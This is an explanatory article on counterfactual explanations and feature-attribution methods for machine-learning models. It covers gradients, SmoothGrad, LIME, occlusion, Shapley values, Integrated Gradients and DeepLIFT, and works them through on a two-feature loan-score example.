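# Counterfactual explanations of machine-learning models: small changes, large changes, reference values and cost

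## What is a counterfactual explanation of a model?

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning model describes how one of the model's outputs would have differed if something else had been different. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant learns that the model would have approved it if their income had been $5,000 higher. This explanation is called counterfactual because the applicant's income was not actually higher. Nobody can read the millions or billions of numbers inside a large model as reasons for its output, but anyone with access to the model can change something, run it again and compare the results.

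A trained model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x), such as a credit score or the probability that a photograph shows a cat. The input is a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as an applicant's income, savings and years in the present job, or the brightness of each pixel. Often a threshold turns the output into a decision, such as approving applicants who score above it and refusing those who score below it. Training sets the model's internal constants, called weights. A counterfactual explanation keeps these weights fixed and changes the input to see how the output changes.

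A counterfactual explanation can change something inside the model instead of its input. A neural network computes its output in stages, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the whole computation as a causal graph, with the input at one end, the output at the other and the activations as nodes in between. An experimenter can alter the input, or keep the original input and overwrite an activation partway through the computation. The paper's example is a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal concept of toxicity or on a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that relies on the concept of toxicity is much more likely to behave safely on new requests.

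Changes also differ in size. The gradient of f at x is the list of rates at which the output changes as each feature varies slightly, written (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ). For a small change d = (d₁, …, dₙ),

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + (∂f/∂x₁)d₁ + … + (∂f/∂xₙ)dₙ.

The approximation becomes exact in the limit of an infinitesimal change. For a finite change, such as the extra 5,000 dollars, it can be badly wrong because the rates may vary as the input changes. The reliable way to find the effect of a finite change is to build a counterfactual input, an altered version of the actual input, and run the model on it.

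### Counterfactual dependence

The idea comes from the philosophy of causation. In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) built on a remark by David Hume and proposed that an event e depends causally on an event c if e would not have occurred without c. Lewis judged such claims by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, according to their overall similarity to the actual world. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. The closest worlds usually match actual history until just before the change, then depart from it through a small violation of natural law, so the causes of the altered event stay the same. Lewis applied the same test to whole ranges of alternatives. A working barometer's reading depends on the air pressure because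 each pressure the air might have had goes with a reading the barometer would then have shown. A model's output depends on its input in the same way, and the function f specifies the output for every possible input.

James Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, built an account of explanation on dependence of this kind. Physicists explain the electric field around a long charged wire with the formula E = λ/(2πε₀r), in which λ is the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. On Woodward's view, the formula explains the field because we can use it to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Doubling the charge density would double the field, doubling the distance would halve it, and replacing a copper wire with an iron one would leave it unchanged. The changes must be interventions. An intervention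 on X changes X from outside and affects Y, if at all, only through X. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, so the needle's movement and the storm go together. But the barometer reading does not explain the storm, because pushing the needle would not cause one.

### Compared with what?

A counterfactual explanation always involves a contrast, because an effect is a difference between two outcomes. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives one definition. In background circumstances B, the effect on Y of changing X from x′ to x is the value Y takes when an intervention sets X to x, minus the value Y takes when an intervention sets X to x′. The choice of x′ can determine whether something counts as a cause. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of Suzy, who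 is allergic to coconut and falls ill after stealing and eating a coconut cake. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the same cake.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of philosophy and psychology, reports that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, even when they don't say what else. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton called this alternative the foil and showed how it determines which of the true causes explain an event. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine when a neighbouring country with the same drought does not. India's failure to store grain might explain that difference. Similarly, a low income may explain why a bank refused an applicant rather than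 approving the loan, but not why it refused that applicant and approved another with an equally low income.

People seldom state the foil, the alternative they have in mind when they ask why something happened, so whoever answers has to guess it. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) studied how people make this guess, using 200 participants and 15 short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window and someone asks why. One group of participants chose the alternative they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups, who did not see the question, judged which alternative was likely to happen next, which was closest to what did happen, and which could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated best with the chosen foils, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what was likely to happen next. The three measures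 overlap a good deal, and the stories concern everyday actions rather than software, but the result gives a reason to doubt that people always ask about the alternative most similar to the facts. Language models had mixed success at the same task. The most frequent choice of GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, matched the human majority on 10 of the 15 stories, while the most frequent choice of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B matched it on 5.

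### Three questions about one output

Someone who wants to explain f(x) can ask three different things, and each calls for its own calculation.

Gradient-based explanations start from the effect of a tiny change in the input. The gradient gives this effect for every feature at once, and nobody has to choose an alternative value because the alternative is right next to the actual input. However, the gradient is only a rate of change at one point. An applicant who could earn 5,000 dollars more can learn from it how the score would start to change as their income rises, but not what the score would be at the higher income.

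To find out what happens if a feature takes a different value, the experimenter builds a counterfactual input x′, runs the model on it and reports the difference in output, f(x) − f(x′). Sometimes the replacement value is part of the question, as when an applicant asks about a particular salary. Otherwise the experimenter has to choose it. To learn how much income contributed to the score, the experimenter needs a reference value that represents the absence of income information, and zero, the average income and the income of a randomly drawn applicant are all candidates. The same choice arises when the experimenter changes an activation inside a network. Mueller and colleagues describe the standard measure, the indirect effect, in which the experimenter runs the model on x and records some quantity m, runs it again on x with one activation z forced to another value, and subtracts the second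 m from the first. When the forced value comes from a run on a different input, researchers call the procedure activation patching.

*What is the smallest change that alters the decision?* Answering this question means fixing a different output and searching for an input that would have produced it. Lipton observed that counterfactuals which run backwards, from a different effect to a different cause, are much vaguer than those which run forwards. If a match had not been struck, it would not have lit, but if it had not lit, we can't tell whether anyone would have struck it. Similarly, a refused applicant might have been approved with a higher income, a smaller debt or a bit of both. Finding the smallest of these changes requires a measure of distance between inputs. Lewis left the weighing of similarities between worlds partly open, and thought it should stay so, but a search program needs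 a formula that sets how many dollars of income count for as much as one year in a job. With that formula, the program can look for the nearest counterfactual, which is the closest input that receives a different decision.

### Changing the input and changing the world

Models are unusually well suited to counterfactual questions. Lipton remarked that people would really like to compare a case as it is with the same case as it would have been, but that in practice they settle for comparing it with a similar case. With a model, an experimenter can make the first comparison by submitting an application, then resubmitting it with one entry changed. If the model involves no randomness, any difference in the score comes from that entry.

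The experimenter, however, has changed only the model's input. Changing the applicant's life can have different effects, because features of a real person affect one another. Suppose a score equals 2 × income + 3 × savings, in suitable units, and that each extra unit of income leads this applicant to save 0.4 units more. Entering an income one unit higher on the form raises the score by 2. Actually earning one unit more raises it by 2 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.2 once the applicant's savings have grown. The first figure describes how the model treats the income entry. The applicant needs the second when deciding whether to look for better-paid work, but running the model can't reveal it, because the 0.4 is a fact about the applicant's habits. Anyone who offers recourse, meaning advice on how to obtain a better decision, has to know or assume something about such facts.

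Comparing past applicants does not supply the missing number either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability distinguishes learning that X has a certain value from setting X to that value. People with high incomes may have larger savings partly because they are older or inherited money. The gap between the average scores of high and low earners would then partly reflect differences that a pay rise would not bring about.

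Changing a model's input can change its prediction even when making the same change in the world would not change the outcome. If a model forecasts storms from barometer readings, entering a lower reading worsens the forecast, so "the model predicted a storm because the reading was low" correctly explains the forecast. But as Woodward points out, pushing the barometer's needle down does not bring rain. A model trained on correlations may rely on many features of this kind, so a correct explanation of its output can mislead anyone who takes it as an explanation of the outcome. Editing one entry and keeping the rest can also produce combinations that no real case shows, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model still returns a score for such an off-distribution input, though no similar training cases shaped that score.

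### A loan score with two sufficient features

A very small model is enough to make these questions hard. Let a loan score depend on two features, a for income and b for savings, each measured on a scale that starts at 0:

f(a, b) = min(a + b, 1).

The score is the sum of the two features until the sum reaches 1, and from there on it stays at 1. The applicant has a = 1 and b = 1. Taking 0 as the absence of a feature, there are four cases:

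| Case | a | b | a + b | f(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual application | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Income removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Savings removed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neural network can compute this function with a single activation between input and output, h = max(0, 1 − a − b), followed by f = 1 − h. The activation measures how far the applicant falls short of a full score. It equals 0 in the first three cases and 1 in the last.

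Either feature alone is enough for the full score. When savings (b) is 1, the score is 1 whatever value income (a) takes, and the same holds for savings when income is 1. By the test of counterfactual dependence, then, the score depends on neither the applicant's income nor the applicant's savings. Yet it depends on the two together, since an applicant with neither scores 0.

Philosophers call this pattern symmetric overdetermination. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactual theories of causation, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit, and either would have broken it. Lewis declined to test the theory on such cases because he had no firm intuition about whether each throw is a cause. According to the encyclopedia, Christopher Hitchcock proposed a weaker test, under which Suzy's throw is a cause if the breaking would have depended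 on it in some possible setting of the other factors, such as one in which Billy does not throw. Income and savings both pass this test in the loan example, because removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0 when the other is set to 0.

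## What does an infinitesimal change to the input reveal?

Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the output from the input and stores the activations. The backward pass runs from the output to the input and applies the chain rule of calculus at every stage. It multiplies the rate at which the output changes with an activation by the rate at which that activation changes with the values used to compute it. The result is the rate at which the output changes with each input feature.

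In the loan network, h = max(0, 1 − a − b) and f = 1 − h, where a is income and b is savings. For an applicant with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the forward pass gives h = 0.3 and f = 0.7. In the backward pass, the rate of change of f with respect to h is −1, and that of h with respect to a is −1, so f changes with income at a rate of (−1) × (−1) = 1. The rate for savings is the same, so the gradient is (1, 1).

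Gradient saliency uses these rates as feature attributions, which are scores meant to show how much each feature contributed to the output. For a photograph, researchers usually combine the rates for a pixel's red, green and blue values into one number and show the results as a heat map, called a saliency map. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a long list of numbers called an embedding, so the gradient contains a list of rates for each token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) treats this list as a vector and uses its length as the token's score. The length is the most the output can change, per unit of distance, when the embedding moves a tiny amount.

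Computing the gradient takes little compute. Liu and colleagues timed the forward pass for one example at 0.069 seconds and the backward pass at 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card. Removing each token of a 1,000-token prompt in turn would take 1,000 more forward passes. The gradient also needs no reference value, and a later section gives a theorem on its exactness for small enough changes.

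How small a change has to be depends on the model and the input. The applicant above could gain up to 0.3 units of income before the score reached its ceiling and the rate of 1 stopped applying. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of language models, tested this on a real network by moving one token's embedding various small distances and measuring the disturbance in later layers. The disturbance grew as the 0.993 power of the distance, or almost in proportion to it. The backward pass requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot run it on a model that a company offers only through an online interface. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this problem with a method that does not use gradients.

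### Gradient times input

Suppose a score's gradient is 0.001 points per dollar of income and 0.05 points per year in the present job. These rates have different units, so they can't be compared to find which feature contributed more. Multiplying each rate by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, puts both in points. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact when the score is a weighted sum of the features. It also works for the applicant with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, where the products, 0.3 and 0.4, add up to the score of 0.7.

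Gradient times input gives a wrong estimate when the slope varies between zero and the feature's actual value. Suppose a score is max(0, x − 10), where x is income, so that income counts only above 10 units. An applicant with x = 12 scores 2, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 12, six times the score. Constants like this 10 occur throughout neural networks, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) identifies them as a source of misleading attributions.

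Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes zero a reference value, often without anyone having chosen it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that if black pixels have the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The result also depends on how a form records income. If the bank records income as the difference from 0.3 and adjusts the network to match, the applicant's entry becomes 0. The score and the gradient stay the same, but gradient times input for income falls from 0.3 to 0. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites Kindermans and colleagues, who found that some saliency methods give different results after such a shift.

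### Saturation

The first section's applicant had a = 1 and b = 1, so 1 − a − b is −1, and h is 0 and stays at 0 when either feature changes slightly. The backward pass multiplies by this zero slope, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0 for each feature, although removing income and savings together would lower the score from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation, when the output has levelled off and the gradient is near zero even though a large change would matter. The zero gradient is correct for an infinitesimal change, since slightly less income would not change the score, but it would be wrong to conclude that income and savings had no part in the score.

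In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan measured how common saturation was in trained networks. They tested GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, on 30 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They multiplied every pixel by a factor α, raised α from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original), and recorded the score of the class the network had chosen. The score levelled off for all 30 images, for most of them by about α = 0.2.

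Some of this flattening could come from the softmax, the final step that turns raw scores into probabilities. A probability p changes with its own raw score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but about 0.006 when p = 0.994. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore checked the raw scores and found that they also levelled off, as did the activations in intermediate layers.

One of their photographs showed a camera, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network could recognise the camera without them.

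Saturation appeared in two other kinds of network. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, the scores of 25 active molecules flattened only between α = 0.9 and α = 1. In a small language model, the researchers scaled the embeddings of ten words and tracked the probability of the next word in 20 passages. All but one of the curves were flat near α = 1. In one sentence, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, although "more" is an obvious reason to expect "than".

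Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that gradients become small only after a network has learned the important features well, when the input is far from the boundary between decisions. If so, gradients are least informative about a model's most confident decisions. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (explained in the next section), adds up the gradients along the path from the black image to the original.

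### From a point to a neighbourhood

Gradient maps of photographs also look speckled, with high values at seemingly random pixels. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might really matter to the network, or the gradient might vary so sharply between nearly identical images that its value at any one of them means little. The second explanation is plausible because the slope changes abruptly in networks built from units like max(0, ·). To look for such variation, the researchers added imperceptible noise to an image and tracked the rates for one pixel along the line from the original to the noisy version. The rates fluctuated strongly, although every image on the line looked the same to a person and the network classified each one correctly.

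They proposed SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + g₁) + … + ∇f(x + gₙ)].

Here ∇f is the gradient, and each g is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The researchers judged the maps by eye, on a sample of 200 images, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. Clearer maps are weak evidence that the discarded speckle was meaningless. The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these invalid images add more noise to the map.

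*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which examines a neighbourhood of the input without using gradients, so it works on any model that returns an output. LIME divides the input into recognisable parts, such as words or patches of an image, and removes random selections of them. It runs the model on each altered input and fits a weighted sum of the parts to the outputs. The fitted coefficients are the explanation. An altered input at distance D from the original has weight exp(−D²/σ²) in the fit, so closer ones count for more. Removing a word or greying out a patch is a finite change, so LIME, unlike the gradient, needs a reference value.

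Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. At the time, LIME took around ten minutes to explain each prediction of an image network.

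Both methods require choosing the width σ, and the choice can determine the result. The table shows the attribution each method gives to income for the loan applicant with a = 1 and b = 1. Savings always get the same attribution as income.

| Width σ | SmoothGrad | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

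The SmoothGrad figures assume independent noise on the two features and unlimited copies. They equal the share of copies in which a + b falls below 1, where the gradient is 1 instead of 0. The LIME figures come from fitting a constant and two coefficients to the four cases in the first section's table, using straight-line distances between them. A narrow neighbourhood gives each feature zero, as the plain gradient does, while a very wide one gives each feature half a point. Both figures are correct because they describe changes of different sizes.

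Real models show the same dependence. *s-LIME* (2022) applied LIME to a wine classifier and found that every coefficient became zero at σ = 0.1. LIME's default for tabular data is 0.75, and its software includes no explanation for that value. *LAMP* (2025) fitted local weighted sums to the behaviour of commercial language models on film reviews. Adapting the neighbourhood size raised R², the share of variation the fit explains, by 0.03 for GPT-4.1-mini and by 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

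### Sanity checks

Without using any model, software that only detects edges can draw a picture similar to a convincing saliency map that outlines the main object in a photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

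One test replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, working from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. The other trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A method that gives much the same map for both networks in a comparison is no use for finding faults in what the model learned.

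Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. It discards negative rates at each max(0, ·) unit during the backward pass, so its numbers are no longer rates at which the output changes. Combining guided backpropagation with GradCAM also failed.

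With random weights, the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird, but the correlation between their signed scores and the original ones fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began. The outline came from multiplying by the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that multiplying even random numbers by an image preserves much of its appearance.

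Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had influenced the sanity check's results. A picture of a digit on a black background contains only one thing to highlight, so a good method might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They built images that joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on labels that depended on only one of the two. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one. This evidence, though it consists of example maps, undermines the original case against guided backpropagation. They concluded that the check might be too weak to tell methods apart.

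Researchers still run these checks, but more cautiously. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing them necessary but not sufficient. The result can also depend on the similarity measure. When *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised an image model with a built-in attribution map, the maps from before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale. Yet the highest-scoring tenth of each map overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

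### Tests on language models

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount. Moving a token's embedding slightly usually produces a point that corresponds to no word. The gradient of a language model therefore describes changes that nobody could type, and researchers have to test whether it is informative about the changes people can make. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of specified changes, such as masking a word, to within a stated tolerance. It rejects gradient methods by this standard because the changes people have in mind are much larger than those the gradient describes.

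Gradients can identify influential words despite saturation. Liu and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 4 billion weights, on an English word-prediction task and a German–English translation task. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Ranking tokens by the length of the gradient caused a much larger fall than ranking them at random in all 12 combinations of model and task. For the smallest Llama model on word prediction, the summary scores were −1.30 for the gradient ranking and −0.26 for the random one. Plain gradients also beat Integrated Gradients, which needed 20 gradient computations, in 7 of the 12 combinations.

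In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a smaller advantage. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by randomly erasing tokens, with probabilities that depended on the attribution scores. In an earlier version of this test, random scores did better than gradients on film reviews, 0.132 against 0.087. But that version kept about 80 words on average with random scores and only 21 with gradients, so Huang and Chan kept the same expected share of the text for every method.

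When the test kept the high-scoring tokens, gradients then did better than random scores on both models, by 0.500 to 0.427 and by 0.467 to 0.365. When it erased those tokens, gradients did better on one model and slightly worse on the other, by 0.490 to 0.499. Most of the methods Huang and Chan tried did better than random scores only when the target share was above one half. They could not tell whether the models need many words of context or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

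The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret than their order. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) multiplied the full set of gradients by the input for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, and the result did not match the models' output. A modified calculation, which holds some of the network's internal quantities fixed while differentiating, reproduced the output to about one part in a million. This calculation accounts for the output on the original input, but changing the text would change the quantities it holds fixed.

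## How do methods that compare the input with a reference share out the credit?

Occlusion measures a feature's contribution by replacing the feature with a reference value and recording how far the output falls. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), researchers slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether the network had located the object or was relying on the scene around it. If x′ is a reference input, which holds a reference value for every feature, the attribution is

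occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′).

For the loan applicant with a = 1 and b = 1 and the reference (0, 0), income gets f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and savings also gets 0. Occlusion moves each feature all the way to its reference value but still gives zero, as the gradient did, because either feature alone is enough for the full score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* makes this point with a network of the same form.

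### Redundancy and interaction

Occlusion gives too much credit, rather than too little, when a high score requires both features. If the score is a × b, removing either feature lowers it from 1 to 0, so each feature gets 1 and the attributions add up to 2, twice the score. Starting from the reference and adding a single feature makes the opposite error in each case. The table shows each feature's attribution for three scores that all rise from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1).

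| Score | Effect of adding the feature alone | Effect of removing it (occlusion) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(a + b, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a × b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) uses the difference in the last column to measure interaction, where a feature's effect depends on the values of the others. Oh's method labels income "redundant" in the first row, because savings can replace it, and "amplified" in the second, because savings makes it effective. The two measurements agree and add up to the score only in the third row, where there is no interaction.

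Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *GRANITE*. If several methods remove features in the same way, their results can differ only because of interactions between features, whether each method measures a feature alone, with all the others present, or as an average over the combinations in between. A method that has to account for the whole score must therefore try features in combination.

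### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the cost of a shared service among the people who use it. To apply it to a model, we start with all features at their reference values, switch them to their actual values one at a time, and credit each feature with the resulting change in output. The credit depends on the order of switching, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

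In the loan example, either income or savings can come first. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and savings adds nothing, so income gets a credit of 1 and savings gets 0. If savings comes first, the credits are reversed. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets a credit of 1/2.

With n features, many orders share the same calculation, because a feature's effect depends only on which features came before it. The set S comes before feature i, and everything else after it, in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders, where |S| is the number of features in S. Grouping the orders in this way gives the formula

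φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

in which the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. For income, S is either empty or contains only savings, and both weights are 1/2:

φ(income) = ½ × [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½ × [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)] = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The two attributions add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). The Shapley value always has this property, called completeness, because the steps in any order lead from f(x′) to f(x) and so add up to f(x) − f(x′). The number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature, so models with many features need the approximations that a later section covers.

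Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. One member, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but it has no width to choose. An altered input that keeps k of the n features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the fit has to match the model exactly at the reference and at the input. In the loan example, this sets the constant to 0 and makes the two coefficients add up to 1. The best fit to the two remaining cases, which both score 1, is then 1/2 for each feature.

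### Integrated Gradients

The Shapley value switches features in jumps. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead move all the features gradually and together, along the straight line from the reference to the input. A fraction α of the way along, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the output there changes with α at the rate

(x₁ − x₁′) ∂f/∂x₁ + … + (xₙ − xₙ′) ∂f/∂xₙ.

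Adding up this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each term in the rate belongs to one feature, so the total splits into one part per feature. Integrated Gradients uses these parts as the attributions:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Completeness follows from the derivation. In the loan example, the line passes through (α, α), where the sum of the features is 2α. The rate for income is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so its average along the line is 1/2. Income has moved by 1, so it gets 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. Savings gets the same, and the total is again 1. Both features now get credit despite the saturation, because the first half of the line lies below the ceiling.

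A program replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness can be used to check whether there are enough points. With 20 points, the loan features get 0.45 each if the program treats the slope at the ceiling as zero. Their total of 0.90 is too low, so the calculation needs more points, and 300 points bring the total to 0.993.

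The method exposed faults in two of the networks that Sundararajan and colleagues examined. One classified questions by the type of answer they required, and it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The other predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because a flaw in the network's design made all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contribute identically.

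### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* introduces DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the reference, then replaces each slope in the backward pass with a ratio of finite changes between the two. In the loan network, let u = 1 − a − b, so that h = max(0, u) and f = 1 − h. From the reference to the input, u falls from 1 to −1, h falls from 1 to 0 and f rises from 0 to 1. The ratio for h and u is therefore (−1)/(−2) = 1/2, whereas the slope at the input is 0. Multiplying the ratios along the route from income to the score gives (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Income has changed by 1, so its attribution is 1/2, and savings gets the same.

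DeepLIFT also handles the previous section's score, max(0, x − 10). At x = 12, it assigns the feature a contribution of 2, which equals the score, whereas gradient times input assigned 12.

However, the ratios depend on how a network arranges its steps. Suppose a score is max(0, income − 1 − debt), so an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 scores 1. One network subtracts the 1 and the debt together, while another first computes max(0, income − 1) and then subtracts the debt. The two networks give every applicant the same score, but with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives income 1.5 and debt −0.5 in the first network, and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sundararajan and colleagues used a similar pair of networks to argue against DeepLIFT.

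### The axioms

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large network, so theorists have listed properties, called axioms, that a reasonable method should have.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). | Occlusion, which gives the loan features a total of 0 instead of 1 |
| Sensitivity | If the input and the reference differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. | Plain gradients, which are zero under saturation |
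| Dummy | A feature that the model ignores gets zero. | Dividing the difference equally among all features |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions. | Rescaling occlusion scores so that they add up correctly |
| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the model, with equal values in the input and in the reference, get equal attributions. | Switching the features in one fixed order |
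| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. | DeepLIFT |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units or zero point, and adjusting the model and reference to match, leaves the attributions unchanged. | Gradient times input |

Some of these properties have practical uses. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that linearity is useful when several models vote on a decision, because the attributions for the vote are the weighted sum of the models' attributions. Affine scale invariance means that a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

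The Shapley value with a fixed reference and Integrated Gradients both satisfy every axiom in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues use a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman to explain why so few methods do. Any method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance must add up gradients along a path from the reference to the input, or average over several such paths. If only one path is allowed, symmetry requires the straight line, which gives Integrated Gradients. The Shapley value also qualifies if averaging is allowed, because it averages over all orders of switching the features, and each order is a path that changes one feature at a time.

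The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the loan applicant has a = 1 and b = 3. Either feature is still enough for the full score, so the Shapley values remain 1/2 and 1/2. The straight line now reaches the ceiling at α = 1/4, and Integrated Gradients gives income 1/4 and savings 3/4. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, link this result to the proportionality axiom, which requires attributions to be in proportion to the features' values when the model depends only on their sum and the reference is zero. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality together with linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance.

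Replacing the proportionality axiom with another, demand monotonicity, leaves the Shapley value as the only method that satisfies all the axioms. Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must not lower its attribution. Integrated Gradients breaks this rule when the score is the smaller of income and savings. If income is 1 and savings is 0.5, savings is the smaller throughout the path and gets the whole 0.5. Raising savings to 3 raises the score to 1, but Integrated Gradients now gives all of it to income, so the attribution to savings falls from 0.5 to 0. The Shapley value for savings rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a case like this and thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer. Someone who wants to know which feature was holding the score back has a reason to choose Integrated Gradients, while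 someone who wants to know which features the score required has a reason to choose the Shapley value.

Other sets of axioms lead to the same methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four sets that each single out Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's claim that three properties, without symmetry, single out the Shapley value. For the product of three features, switching the features from their reference values to their input values in one fixed order satisfies all three properties and gives the last feature all the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature a third.

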